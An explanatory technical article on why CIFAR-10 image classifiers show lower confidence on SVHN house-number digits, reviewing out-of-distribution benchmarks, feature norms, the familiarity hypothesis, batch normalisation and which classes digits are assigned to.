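A person comparing the two datasets would notice differences in content before differences in smoothness or contrast. A typical SVHN image shows one printed or painted digit in the centre, on a sign, door or wall of fairly even colour, often with parts of neighbouring digits at the sides. The crop covers only a small patch of a building or sign, so it contains almost no scenery. CIFAR-10 images show an animal or vehicle in the foreground, often with some of its usual surroundings, such as sky behind an airplane or grass around a horse.

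If a network's confidence drops on a digit, the cause could be the unfamiliar character, the missing scenery, the stray strokes at the sides or the smooth surface. The cause matters for predicting how the network will respond to other unfamiliar images.

### Semantic and covariate shift

*Semantic shift* is a change in what the images show, so that the training classes no longer apply. *Covariate shift* is a change in how the images look, but the classes still apply. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that compares about 40 detection methods on common test sets, illustrates covariate shift with a blurry photograph of a dog, which a classifier should still recognise as a dog. A photograph of an apple falls outside CIFAR-10's classes however sharp it is, so an ideal system would flag it.

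*TASTE* (Kozyra and Reinert, 2026), which presents a detector for shifts that affect a model's predictions, defines covariate shift as a change in P(x) while P(y | x) stays the same, where x is an image and y is its label. A test set with more blurry photographs of dogs can fit this definition, since the blurry dogs are still dogs. House-number digits don't fit it, because none of CIFAR-10's ten classes is the right label for a photograph of a 7.

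Zhang and colleagues also give a formal definition of out-of-distribution data, which they say earlier work lacked. A new distribution is out-of-distribution if, for every δ between 0 and 1, there is a region D of image–label pairs such that

P_new(D) > δ, and P_train(D) < ε for every ε > 0.

Here, a dataset is out-of-distribution if almost all of its data lies where the training distribution has zero probability. SVHN qualifies by its labels alone, because no CIFAR-10 image is labelled as a digit. A digit image would therefore be out-of-distribution even if its colours, texture and background perfectly matched those of a CIFAR-10 image.

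The digit images in SVHN differ from the CIFAR-10 training images in both content and appearance. The table compares SVHN with other test sets for a CIFAR-10 classifier.

| | Similar appearance | Different appearance |
|---|---|---|
| One of the training classes | CIFAR-10 test images | CIFAR-10-C, the artificially damaged test images |
| None of the training classes | CIFAR-100, or a CIFAR-10 class left out of training | SVHN |

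A high AUROC on SVHN therefore doesn't show which change the network reacted to. A network that has low confidence on images without a familiar animal or vehicle could get the same score as one that has low confidence on any smooth image with little detail, including an airplane against a clear sky.

### Three labels for one dataset

Researchers disagree about what kind of shift SVHN represents. Zhang and colleagues list it as *far-OOD*, along with handwritten digits, textures and scenes, because these sets differ from CIFAR-10 in both meaning and low-level statistics. Their *near-OOD* sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which, like CIFAR-10, show specific things. They treat "near" and "far" as "hard" and "easy", so the far-OOD label implies that digits will be easy to detect.

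The prediction that far-OOD sets are easier to detect can turn out wrong for CIFAR-10, because its OOD test sets were grouped by content. ImageNet's 1,000 classes are too varied for such a grouping, so its OOD test sets were sorted by how well existing detectors did on them, which makes the far-OOD sets easier by construction.

In *Don't Collapse Your Features*, Ray (2026) found that CenterLoss, a training term that pulls the features of each class closer together, makes detection worse. Ray calls SVHN a "domain shift" and reserves "semantic shift" for 50 CIFAR-100 classes with no direct counterpart in CIFAR-10. Elsewhere, "domain shift" usually means that the images look different but the classes still apply, so the network should keep working, as when a system trained on sunny roads has to recognise cars in snow. Ray can't mean that here, because SVHN differs from CIFAR-10 in content as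 well as appearance. A CIFAR-10 network has no correct class for a digit, and Ray's detector is supposed to reject it.

Kozyra and Reinert call SVHN *semantic OOD* and contrast it with CIFAR-10-C, their example of covariate shift. The label suggests that a detector that succeeds on SVHN is responding to unfamiliar content. But they also describe SVHN's backgrounds and colour statistics as markedly different from CIFAR-10's. This overstates the colour difference, at least for averages, since Nalisnick and colleagues found that SVHN's mean pixel values lie within the range of CIFAR-10's.

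Of the three labels, only "far-OOD" covers both changes, though its assumption about difficulty needs checking.

### The objection that low-level statistics are enough

Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, argue that tests such as CIFAR-10 against SVHN are poor benchmarks for practical detection. They reason that users want an object classifier to keep working when the camera or image compression changes, and to raise an alarm when the object is new. Pairing two separately collected datasets changes all of these at once. When the test images are noise, scenes or house numbers, they write, low-level image statistics are enough to tell the datasets apart. A detector could therefore score well by reacting to the differences it should ignore.

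They add that the task determines which differences count as semantic. A bed in the middle of a kitchen is an anomaly for a system that classifies rooms, but the unusual room should make no difference to a system that recognises beds.

To show how easy some benchmarks are, Ahmed and Courville modelled CIFAR-10's pixel values with a mixture of three Gaussians per colour channel and used the likelihood as a detection score. The model does not represent shape, yet its average precision (a form of AUPR) was 99.0% on shrunken TinyImageNet images, 99.8% on shrunken LSUN scenes and 99.2% on iSUN scenes. On cropped LSUN scenes it was only 58.1%. Many of those crops are patches of nearly uniform colour, and using the amount of edge detail alone as the score gave about 87.5%.

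They did not report this baseline for SVHN. It would probably do badly there because digits, like the LSUN crops, are smooth and low in variance, which tends to raise their likelihood. The compressed file sizes that Serrà and colleagues measured support the objection better, since they separate SVHN digits from CIFAR-10 images well but barely separate CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images.

These results establish that low-level differences are enough to detect digits, but not that a trained classifier relies on them, since its features may also capture content.

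### Holding out a class

Ahmed and Courville instead leave one class out of training and use its images as the unfamiliar ones. For CIFAR-10 this means training ten classifiers, each on nine classes. Since all the images come from the same dataset, differences in cameras, cropping and collection matter much less. The classes may still differ in scenery; for example, a network trained without ships has probably seen less water.

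They trained a 28-layer wide residual network for each held-out class and repeated the experiment three times. They reported average precision because they thought AUROC makes results look too good when anomalies are rare. One test image in ten belongs to the held-out class, so random scores would give an average precision of about 10%.

With confidence as the detection score, the average precision was 34.9%, although the networks correctly classified 96.0% of images from their nine known classes. Deer were easiest to detect, at 49.1%, and automobiles hardest, at 14.1%. Trucks were still among the training classes when automobiles were held out, which may explain why the networks were so confident about automobiles. The pixel-Gaussian baseline reached only 11.2%, so such low-level statistics are almost useless in this test.

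Adding a second training task, predicting how far an image had been rotated, raised average precision to 40.2% and accuracy to 96.8%. Ahmed and Courville think that predicting rotation encourages a network to learn the overall form of an object. They also found that masking part of each training image raised accuracy slightly while average precision fell from 34.9% to 34.4%. They take this as a sign that better accuracy doesn't guarantee better detection, but the fall is within the variation between runs.

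Zhang and colleagues agree that held-out classes suit the study of near-OOD detection, but object that splitting a small dataset leaves too few classes on either side to represent real conditions. They prefer CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar set. It comes from the same Tiny Images collection as CIFAR-10, so the covariate shift is small, and the classifier can still train on all ten classes. They kept SVHN but dropped the shrunken LSUN and TinyImageNet sets, on which the pixel-Gaussian baseline did so well, because those images contain obvious artefacts.

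### Why unrelated images still matter

The test is worth keeping because, in practice, a classifier can receive pictures that have nothing to do with its task. One of Ahmed and Courville's examples is a website where naturalists upload photographs for a program to identify. The program should refer new species to an expert, but sooner or later somebody will upload a street sign by mistake. Rejecting that picture because of its flat background would be acceptable, since the program has no useful answer for it.

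Digits also meet Ahmed and Courville's criterion for an anomaly, because they differ in content from CIFAR-10 images. Ahmed and Courville object to the easy clues that come with this difference. They allow that such datasets may have some value as a very preliminary check of reliability, and for diagnosing odd behaviour such as the high likelihoods that density models assign to digits. The reply supports this use of SVHN more than it supports ranking detectors by small differences in their scores on digits, since a system that rejects street signs may still accept a new species of frog.

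A detector that relies on appearance can also wrongly reject images of the training classes that look different from the training images. To measure this, Zhang and colleagues use *full-spectrum* detection, which adds blurred, restyled or newly collected images of those classes to the images the detector should accept. They found that all current methods did much worse on this test than on the standard one, but they ran it only with ImageNet classifiers.

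### Changing one factor at a time

Altering the digits and keeping everything else fixed is a more direct way to find out what a network reacts to. Each alteration needs a control, because the editing itself can add features that the network reacts to.

- **Grey-scale digits** would test the role of colour. The objects would have to be grey as well, or the lack of colour would itself give the digits away.
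- **Matched colour statistics** would give digits the same channel means and variances as objects. The flat background and the character would remain.
- **Digits pasted onto CIFAR-10 backgrounds** would supply the missing sky, grass or water. Pasting leaves artificial edges, so a fair comparison would paste cut-out animals and vehicles in the same way.

Painting over the digit would show whether the background alone is enough to lower the classifier's confidence. The image would still be out-of-distribution, because a blank wall isn't one of CIFAR-10's ten classes.

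Altering the detector gives less direct evidence. Ray's detector combines features from an early stage of a ResNet-18, which Ray describes as capturing texture and colour, with features from the last stage, which represent content. Removing the early features lowered the AUROC on digits from 0.916 to 0.899 but barely changed it on the filtered CIFAR-100 images, from 0.896 to 0.897. Ray instead compares the reduced detector with a version trained without CenterLoss, and in that comparison the AUROC falls by 0.038 on digits and 0.011 on CIFAR-100. In both comparisons, texture and colour seem to help more with digits than with unfamiliar objects.

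This evidence is weak because each figure comes from a single training run. Ray also used 5,000 SVHN test digits to tune the last stage of the detector and evaluated it on the rest. The split was random, so digits from one house number could end up in both parts. Tuning on digits doesn't seem to have helped much, though, since a version tuned only on noise scored 0.922 on digits, slightly above the 0.916 of the version tuned on them.

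Kozyra and Reinert's results on CIFAR-10-C isolate covariate shift, since the corrupted images still show the training classes. With confidence as the score, the AUROC was 0.695 for reduced contrast and 0.617 for Gaussian blur, compared with an average of 0.803 for five datasets with foreign content, including SVHN. Digits have less contrast and detail than objects, so if these two corruptions imitate SVHN well enough, appearance accounts for only part of the drop in confidence. However, the imitation is rough and doesn't reproduce SVHN's layout or lack of scenery.

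### SVHN and CIFAR-100 compared

CIFAR-100 differs from CIFAR-10 in content but looks much the same, so testing one network on both CIFAR-100 and SVHN shows how much easier SVHN's larger shift is to detect. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) reports such results for seven methods trained on CIFAR-10. Each method produces a *credal set*, a range of plausible probability distributions over the classes instead of a single one. The detection score is the difference between the highest and lowest entropy in that set. The table gives mean AUROCs over three runs for four of the methods.

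| Method | CIFAR-100 (near) | SVHN (far) | Places365 (far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CreEns, based on an ensemble of networks | 0.917 | 0.970 | 0.919 |
| CreBNN, based on Bayesian networks | 0.867 | 0.892 | 0.872 |
| EffCre, a cheaper approximation | 0.859 | 0.911 | 0.871 |
| CreWare, Löhr and colleagues' own method | 0.931 | 0.980 | 0.941 |

All seven methods detected SVHN digits better than CIFAR-100 images, by 0.025 to 0.056. CreEns ranked 8.3% of pairs in the wrong order with CIFAR-100 and 3.0% with SVHN. The Bayesian method improved much less and still misranked 10.8% of pairs with SVHN.

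Places365, a collection of scene photographs, is also far-OOD, but it was barely easier than CIFAR-100 for any method, with a largest difference of 0.012. This is possibly because scenes contain the sky, grass and water that often accompany CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles, while images of digits do not. The table isn't enough to confirm this, since the two far-OOD sets differ in many other ways.

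SVHN isn't always easier to detect than CIFAR-100, because the order can depend on the score used. Ray tested several scores on the same ordinary ResNet-18 and the same images. Confidence gave an AUROC of 0.859 on SVHN and 0.827 on the filtered CIFAR-100 images. The order reversed with the energy score, which combines all ten logits (0.838 on SVHN and 0.855 on CIFAR-100), and with ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly alters the image (0.847 and 0.856).

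Ray's network was weak, with 87.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and removing the classes closest to CIFAR-10 should have made CIFAR-100 easier. Even so, Ray counts SVHN among the hardest test sets and uses its images as "hard" examples for tuning, whereas Zhang and colleagues put it in their easy group.

In their own benchmark, too, the far-OOD sets were not always easier to detect than the near-OOD sets. With a ResNet-18 that classified 95.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, confidence had an average AUROC of 0.880 on the near-OOD sets and 0.907 on the four far-OOD sets, a modest gain for such different images. RankFeat, another detection method, scored lower on the far-OOD sets (0.759) than on the near-OOD sets (0.795). When they trained the network on CIFAR-100 instead and used CIFAR-10 as one of the near-OOD sets, confidence also scored lower on the far-OOD sets (0.778) than on the near-OOD sets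 (0.803).

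## What a digit does to the network's features and outputs

If a network is less confident on digits than on objects, its internal responses to the two must differ at some stage between the pixels and the softmax. Researchers have measured some of these stages on SVHN. The evidence for other stages comes from noisy photographs or from object classes left out of training, and it may not apply to digits.

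### From pixels to logits

A convolutional network passes an image through a series of blocks. Each block slides *filters*, small grids of weights, across its input. Each filter produces a *channel*, a map of its response at each position, and a block's channels together form its *feature map*. A rectified linear unit (ReLU) follows most filters and sets negative responses to zero. Filters in the first blocks respond mainly to edges and colour changes, which digits also contain. Later filters respond to larger patterns that help distinguish the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and a digit should match few of these.

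After the last block, the network averages each channel over all positions. A ResNet-18 has 512 channels at this point, so the result is a *feature vector* f of 512 numbers. Its length,

‖f‖ = √(f₁² + … + f₅₁₂²),

is the *feature norm*. The logit for class k is

zₖ = wₖ · f + bₖ = ‖wₖ‖ ‖f‖ cos θₖ + bₖ,

where wₖ contains the weights for class k, θₖ is the angle between wₖ and f, and bₖ is a constant called the bias. Shortening f without changing its direction moves every logit towards its bias. If the biases are similar, the softmax then gives more even probabilities.

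| Stage | Change compared with familiar objects | Images used to measure it |
|---|---|---|
| All blocks except the last | Weaker responses | SVHN digits |
| Last block, before averaging | Responses no longer weak | SVHN digits |
| Late layers | Weaker responses as noise increases | CIFAR-10 images with added noise |
| Feature vector | Shorter | CIFAR-10 classes left out of training |
| Largest logit | Smaller | CIFAR-10 classes left out of training |
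| Softmax | Lower confidence | SVHN digits, among others |

### Feature norms on SVHN

The most direct measurements come from Yu, Shin and colleagues (2022), in *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection*. They trained three kinds of network on CIFAR-10 and measured how strongly each block responded. For each channel, they set negative values to zero, squared the rest, summed the squares over all positions and took the square root. They then averaged the results over channels to get the block's norm.

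SVHN digits had low norms in every block except the last. Shrunken LSUN scenes contain more fine detail than CIFAR-10 images. Their norms were higher than those of objects in the early blocks, then fell in the deeper ones. Yu and colleagues explain this pattern by noting that early filters detect edges. Digits activate these filters weakly because they have little fine detail, as their small compressed size indicates.

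In the ResNet-18, the second-to-last block separated the datasets best. Its features had a smaller norm for the digit than for the object in 98.7% of digit-object pairs. The figure was 99.2% for a 28-layer WideResNet and 98.2% for VGG11, an older 11-layer design. Yu and colleagues chose these blocks without using digits. They cut training images into nine squares, shuffled the squares, and picked the block whose norm fell most on the shuffled images.

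The norms on digits are probably low largely because the images have plain surfaces. Places365 scenes are about as complex as CIFAR-10 images, and the same ResNet-18 block gave the scene the smaller norm in only 84.6% of pairs. Scenes, like digits, lack a prominent animal or vehicle, so that absence alone doesn't seem to lower the norm as much as SVHN does.

Digits could have short feature vectors despite the result for the last block, because Yu and colleagues measured the feature map before averaging. Suppose a channel has 16 positions. If one position has a response of 4 and the others 0, the channel's norm is 4 and its average is 0.25. If all 16 have a response of 1, the norm is again 4 but the average is 1. Digits could therefore have a large norm in the last block and still produce a short feature vector if they activate late filters strongly in a few places, but the block measurements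 don't show whether they do.

Berger, Paschali and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used t-SNE to plot the last-layer activations of a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. t-SNE arranges high-dimensional points on a plane so that close neighbours stay close. The ten CIFAR-10 classes formed clearly separate clusters, and the digits were distinguishable from them. The plot can't show whether the digits' activation vectors were shorter, because t-SNE doesn't preserve lengths.

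Huang, Li and colleagues (2020) found in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection* that the features of OOD samples with bounded norms concentrate around a single centre, away from the features of familiar images. If digits follow this pattern, their last-layer features should be more alike than their varied colours and shapes would suggest.

### The familiarity hypothesis

Short feature vectors could result from an absence of familiar patterns. Dietterich and Guyer (2022), in *The Familiarity Hypothesis*, propose that out-of-distribution detectors based on a classifier's logits succeed mainly because unfamiliar images lack features the network has learned, and much less because the network detects anything new in them. For example, a network might have a feature that responds to wheels and raises the logits for automobile and truck. An image without wheels doesn't activate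 that feature, so both logits are lower.

They cite an earlier experiment in which a network trained on six CIFAR-10 classes produced much shorter feature vectors for the other four. To find out why, they trained a DenseNet on six classes and counted the features with an activation above 1. Images of the known classes had about ten such features on average, and images of the new classes had about six, which accounts for at least part of the difference in length.

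Another experiment tested whether the missing features describe the object or its background. Dietterich and Guyer used PASCAL VOC, a collection of photographs in which annotators have outlined each object. They trained a classifier on eight classes, blurred the objects but not the backgrounds in test photographs, and recorded how each feature changed. A feature that weakens when the object is blurred is a *presence feature*, since it responds to something in the object, and one that strengthens is an *absence feature*.

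When the classifier was given 857 photographs from seven new classes, presence features with a positive weight for the predicted class accounted for nearly all the variation in the largest logit. In the photograph where this logit was smallest, weaker activity in these features lowered it by 6.23 compared with the average for known images, and all other features together lowered it by about 1.29.

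The hypothesis also led to three predictions, which Dietterich and Guyer tested:

- **Hiding a familiar object should make it look unfamiliar.** When they blurred the known objects, the AUROC for telling known from new classes fell from 0.671 to 0.540.
- **Learning more features should help.** With ten known classes from CIFAR-100, training on 80 additional classes raised the AUROC from 0.757 to 0.886.
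- **The largest logit should work better than a distance that uses all features.** On the CIFAR-10 split, the largest logit had an AUROC of 0.883. The Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far a feature vector lies from the nearest class average relative to the usual spread of the features, had 0.597.

None of these tests used digits, and the last result does not seem to hold for them. Berger and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 networks on SVHN and got an AUROC of 0.984 with the Mahalanobis distance and 0.939 with confidence. The comparison is inexact because they used confidence instead of the largest logit and computed the distance from 40,960 activations in a hidden layer. Still, it suggests that the network's features reflect something unusual about digits besides the absence of animals and vehicles. The familiarity hypothesis could still explain why confidence falls, since confidence depends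 only on the logits.

A short vector isn't necessarily unusual by the Mahalanobis measure either. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) describes an experiment that progressively scaled down the feature vectors of OOD images in SwinV2, a different type of image network. The distance-based detector accepted all of these images as in-distribution when the vectors were half their original length, and still did when they had shrunk to zero.

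The hypothesis also implies that an unfamiliar image can get a high logit if it contains familiar patterns. *From Coarse to Fine Grained Open Set Recognition* (2024) calls this the "familiarity trap" and applies it to new classes that closely resemble the training classes. In Ahmed and Courville's experiments, for example, a network that had learned trucks had difficulty detecting automobiles as new. Digits don't resemble any CIFAR-10 class as a whole, but a straight stroke or the edge of a sign could still activate a filter that usually responds to part of a vehicle.

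### Reversion to a constant prediction

Missing features explain why logits shrink, but not what the network predicts once they have. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, propose that predictions move towards the *optimal constant solution* (OCS), the best single prediction for a network that has to ignore its input. For training labels y₁ to y_N and a loss function L, it is

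f* = argmin_f (1/N) Σᵢ L(f, yᵢ).

For an ordinary classifier, the optimal constant prediction f* gives each class a probability equal to its share of the training labels. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so f* is 0.1 for every class.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on shifted versions of the data. The shifts included artificial damage to CIFAR-10 images, sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes, and product reviews by different customers. To measure the size of a shift, they trained a simple classifier to tell the shifted data from the training data. They measured the distance between a classifier's prediction p and the constant with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for CIFAR-10 is

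Σₖ pₖ ln(pₖ / 0.1) = ln 10 − H(p),

where H is the predictive entropy. A prediction with a confidence of 0.943 and the rest spread evenly has a distance of 1.96 nats, and one with a confidence of 0.451 a distance of 0.41.

Kang and colleagues found that predictions moved closer to the constant as the shift grew. The trend held across their datasets, in convolutional networks and transformers, and with three loss functions. One of these losses trains a network to predict a mean and a variance. The predicted variance rose with the shift, so the trend isn't simply that all outputs get smaller.

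**Weaker signals in late layers.** To explain the trend, Kang and colleagues examined a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They wrote the network as

f(x) = g(σ(Wφ(x) + b)),

where φ(x) is the representation that enters some layer, W and b are that layer's weights and biases, σ is the ReLU and g is the rest of the network. They then compared the average of ‖Wφ(x)‖² for noisy images with its average for training images. In the later layers the ratio fell as they added noise, and the fall became larger from layer to layer.

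The likely cause is that the representations match the weights less well. A trained weight matrix W responds strongly to only a few directions in its input. Representations of training images lie mostly along these directions. Representations of noisy images lie less along them, so multiplying by W shortens these representations more.

If Wφ(x) shrinks to zero, the output becomes g(σ(b)), which is the same for every image. Kang and colleagues calculated this output for a layer near the end of the network and found that it closely matched the optimal constant solution. When the signal is very weak, the prediction therefore comes from the biases, and in a CIFAR-10 classifier it is nearly uniform.

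They also proved that small outputs can arise this way in a simplified network with two classes and no biases. Training drives each weight matrix in such a network towards a single dominant direction as the network gets deeper and wider. If an unfamiliar image's representation doesn't align with that direction in any one layer, the output is small. When the network has one final bias, that bias depends only on the training examples closest to the decision boundary. It approximates the optimal constant if the classes appear among those examples in the same proportions as in the whole training set.

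The pattern did not hold for adversarial images, which an attacker has changed slightly to mislead the network. In a network for handwritten digits, these images produced larger norms than ordinary ones in every layer, and their predictions were farther from the constant. The pattern also failed in a network that estimated people's ages from face photographs. Blurring the photographs lowered the norms, but replacing scattered pixels with extreme values, called impulse noise, raised them. Kang and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles, since it predicted higher ages for noisier faces.

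Their CIFAR-10 experiments used noise and other artificial corruptions, not SVHN. They studied only covariate shift, whereas digits also differ from objects in content. The two shifts differ in appearance too, because noise adds fine detail to an image, while digits have less detail than objects. The blurred faces are perhaps a closer match for the smoothness of digits, and the norm did fall on those images.

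The two sets of measurements also differ on where in the network the response is weak. Kang and colleagues found the weakest signals near the end of the network, while Yu and colleagues found low norms on digits everywhere except the last block. They used different networks and measured slightly different quantities, but the conflict is a good reason not to assume digits behave like noise.

A classifier can still name a class when its outputs return to the constant. Kang and colleagues compared an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier with a network trained to predict the reward for each choice: 1 for the right class, −4 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. This network's optimal constant, the best prediction it could make without using the image, is 0 for abstaining and (1 − 9 × 4)/10 = −3.5 for each class. As they added noise to photographs of automobiles, the network's predictions approached these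 values and it abstained more often. The ordinary classifier almost never abstained.

### How much the logits must shrink

Even a much shorter feature vector can give a confident prediction, because the softmax is exponential. Suppose an image of an object has one logit of 10 and nine logits of 0. An unfamiliar image has a feature vector in the same direction but shorter. If the biases are zero, all its logits are smaller by the same factor. If the largest is s, the softmax confidence is exp(s) / (exp(s) + 9).

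| Length of the feature vector | Largest logit | Confidence | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 | 0.9996 | 0.004 |
| 50% | 5 | 0.943 | 0.345 |
| 20% | 2 | 0.451 | 1.895 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.232 | 2.229 |

Halving the vector lowers confidence by less than 0.06. Confidence falls to 0.9 when the vector has lost 56% of its length and the largest logit is about 4.4, and most of the drop in confidence comes after that.

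Training creates this margin because the usual loss, −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct class, keeps falling as p approaches 1. Yu and colleagues point out that this pushes the network towards large weights and, for its training images, long feature vectors. The logits of an unfamiliar image can then shrink a lot before the softmax flattens noticeably. A detection score that uses the logits or the feature norm directly could reflect this shrinkage earlier.

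The feature vector's direction also affects confidence. If two logits are 10 and the other eight are 0, confidence is about 0.5 and stays there however much longer the vector gets. A long vector that points between two classes can therefore give lower confidence than a shorter one that points at a single class, such as the half-length vector in the table. Lower confidence on a digit is consistent with a shorter vector, a less clear direction or both.

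### Overconfidence far from the training data

A theorem by Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, seems to predict the opposite of reversion to a constant. It states that for almost any input x to a ReLU network, multiplying x by a large enough number α brings the confidence as close to 1 as one likes. The proof has three steps:

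1. A ReLU network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of regions with flat boundaries. Within each region the logits are linear functions of the input plus a constant, Vx + a.
2. As α grows, αx moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line cannot leave one and return to it later. Since their number is finite, it eventually stays in a single region.
3. In that region the logit for class k is α(vₖ · x) + aₖ, where vₖ is row k of V. The class with the largest vₖ · x leads the others by an amount that grows in proportion to α, and its probability approaches 1.

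Suppose the leading class's logit gains 0.5 on each of the other nine for every unit of α. Ignoring the constants, its lead is 5 at α = 10 and 10 at α = 20, so confidence rises from 0.943 to 0.9996. This growth requires only that no two rows of V are identical, which Hein and colleagues consider almost certain in a normally trained network. Dividing all logits by a fixed temperature doesn't prevent it, because the lead still grows without limit as α increases.

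The theorem describes what happens as an input grows until the constants no longer matter. Kang and colleagues studied inputs of ordinary size that match the learned weights poorly, and in their experiments the signal shrinks until little besides the constants remains. Both results can be true of the same network because they concern different kinds of input.

Digits belong to the second kind. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so scaling a digit whose brightest value is 0.8 by more than 1.25 produces an invalid image. Hein and colleagues note that the theorem doesn't directly apply to images for this reason. Normalisation doesn't move digits outwards either, since normalised digits vary slightly less than objects.

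Limiting pixels to valid values doesn't guarantee low confidence, however. Hein and colleagues multiplied images of uniform random noise by increasing factors until a CIFAR-10 network reached a confidence of 99.9%. The median factor was 8.1. When they projected the results back to valid pixel values, the network still had a confidence above 95% on 99.9% of the images. At a factor of 8.1, this projection sets about 88% of the values to the maximum, so the images are mostly white with scattered darker or coloured pixels, quite unlike house numbers.

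The theorem determines little about how a network responds to digits. In the same paper, Hein and colleagues trained a second network to have low confidence on smoothed noise and on the most misleading images close to it. The theorem still holds for this network, which reached 99.9% confidence on noise scaled by a median factor of 45.3. Yet its mean confidence on SVHN was 0.263, compared with 0.800 for the ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, both networks had a mean confidence of 0.764. The training apparently affected the response to digits much more than the response to unfamiliar objects.

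Some network designs provably avoid high confidence in the original classes far from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove that networks built from radial basis functions, whose outputs depend on the distance to stored training points, approach uniform probabilities there. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) adds a class to the network and proves that it dominates the original ones far from the data. Since digits are not far away in this sense, neither proof guarantees low confidence on them.

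### Batch normalisation

Batch normalisation can change the size of a digit's features before they reach the last layer. For each channel, it computes

y = γ (x − μ) / √(v + ε) + β,

where μ and v are the mean and variance, either stored from training or computed from the current batch, γ and β are learned constants, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

Suppose a channel has a mean response of 2 to objects, with a standard deviation of 1, and a mean response of 0.5 to digits, with a standard deviation of 0.25. Let γ be 1 and β be 0, and ignore ε. The output for a digit then depends on the source of the statistics:

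| Source of the statistics | Mean | Standard deviation | Output for a response of 0.5 | Output for a response of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stored from training | 2 | 1 | −1.5 | −1.25 |
| Batch of half objects, half digits | 1.25 | 1.05 | −0.72 | −0.48 |
| Batch of digits only | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | 1 |

When the layer uses stored statistics, both responses are negative, so the ReLU sets them to zero. If it instead uses the statistics of a batch containing only digits, it shifts and stretches the responses to the mean and variance that objects normally produce, and the stronger response passes the ReLU. This removes the channel's overall weakness on digits, the kind of difference that Yu and colleagues measured.

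This doesn't necessarily make digits harder to detect. Batch normalisation treats each channel separately, so relations between channels can remain unusual, and the changes pass through many later layers. Van Amersfoort and colleagues warned that the mistake makes this kind of test too easy. The arithmetic for one layer isn't enough to predict whether confidence rises or falls, but the result for a digit does depend on the other images in its batch, which it wouldn't if the network used stored statistics.

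Normalising with stored statistics can also enlarge responses. If a channel's response to objects has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, a response of 0.8 becomes 6. Yu and colleagues argue that this contributes to large norms on OOD images in a ResNet, where each block adds its output to its input. They compared the usual ResNet-18, which normalises after each convolution, with a version that normalises before it. Normalising before each convolution raised the AUROC of the block norm from 0.846 to 0.908 on Places365 but left it at 0.987 on SVHN.

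The fall in late-layer norms also does not depend on batch normalisation, at least for noise. Kang and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with batch normalisation, with layer normalisation (which uses statistics from a single image), and with neither. All three versions showed similar trends as the noise increased.

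## Which object classes digits receive, and how confidently

A CIFAR-10 classifier assigns every digit to the class with the largest of its ten logits, even when the digit activates the network only weakly. Digits could spread evenly over the ten classes or gather in a few. Researchers who develop OOD detectors have little reason to count how many digits each class receives, because confidence works the same way as a detection score whichever class the network assigns. The count below comes from work on a different problem and covers a single CIFAR-10 network.

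### A count of assigned classes

In *knowledge distillation*, a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). In *Effectiveness of Arbitrary Transfer Sets for Data-free Knowledge Distillation*, Nayak, Mopuri and Chakraborty (2020) tested whether this works with images unrelated to the teacher's training data. One of their teachers was an AlexNet that classified 83.03% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. They ran 50,000 SVHN images through it and counted how many it assigned to each class, then did the same with random noise and with Clevr, a set of synthetic images.

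The paper gives the dataset's size as 73,257, so the digits apparently came from SVHN's training set. The paper numbers the classes from 0 to 9, and the names in the table are correct only if it uses CIFAR-10's usual order.

| Assigned class | SVHN digits | Share of digits | Random noise | Clevr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1,719 | 3.4% | 0 | 11,205 |
| Automobile | 34 | <0.1% | 0 | 461 |
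| Bird | 7,886 | 15.8% | 15 | 1,416 |
| Cat | 27,073 | 54.1% | 1 | 5,937 |
| Deer | 1,803 | 3.6% | 13 | 129 |
| Dog | 7,761 | 15.5% | 0 | 22,472 |
| Frog | 23 | <0.1% | 49,971 | 1,680 |
| Horse | 2,509 | 5.0% | 0 | 2,186 |
| Ship | 928 | 1.9% | 0 | 138 |
| Truck | 264 | 0.5% | 0 | 4,376 |

The network labelled more than half of the digits as cats, and 85% as cats, birds or dogs. It assigned only 6% to the four vehicle classes, which make up 40% of the training images. The shares of digits across the classes have an entropy of 1.41 nats, about the same as an even split over four classes, compared with 2.303 for an even split over all ten.

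Nayak and colleagues did not break the counts down by digit, so the counts are not evidence that certain digits resemble cats. The cat class must contain several different digits, since no single digit is common enough in SVHN to account for all the images in it. The network may have reacted to the characters, to the plain surfaces behind them, or to something else that many SVHN images share.

The most common class also depends on the kind of image. The network classified nearly all the noise images as frogs, the class that received the fewest digits, and most Clevr images as dogs or airplanes. Nayak and colleagues attribute the uneven counts to "disproportionate classification regions", meaning that the network divides unrelated images very unequally among its classes, but this describes the result more than it explains it.

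The biases in the last layer could contribute to the lopsided count. Suppose a digit's features are so weak that every logit is close to its bias, and the bias is 0.1 for "cat" and 0 for the other classes. The probability of "cat" is only 0.109, but it is still the largest, so the classifier labels every such digit "cat". A lopsided count therefore doesn't imply high confidence, and the table doesn't show how many of the 27,073 digits labeled "cat" were near-ties. Biases can't be the whole explanation, because they would send weak noise images to the same class as weak digits.

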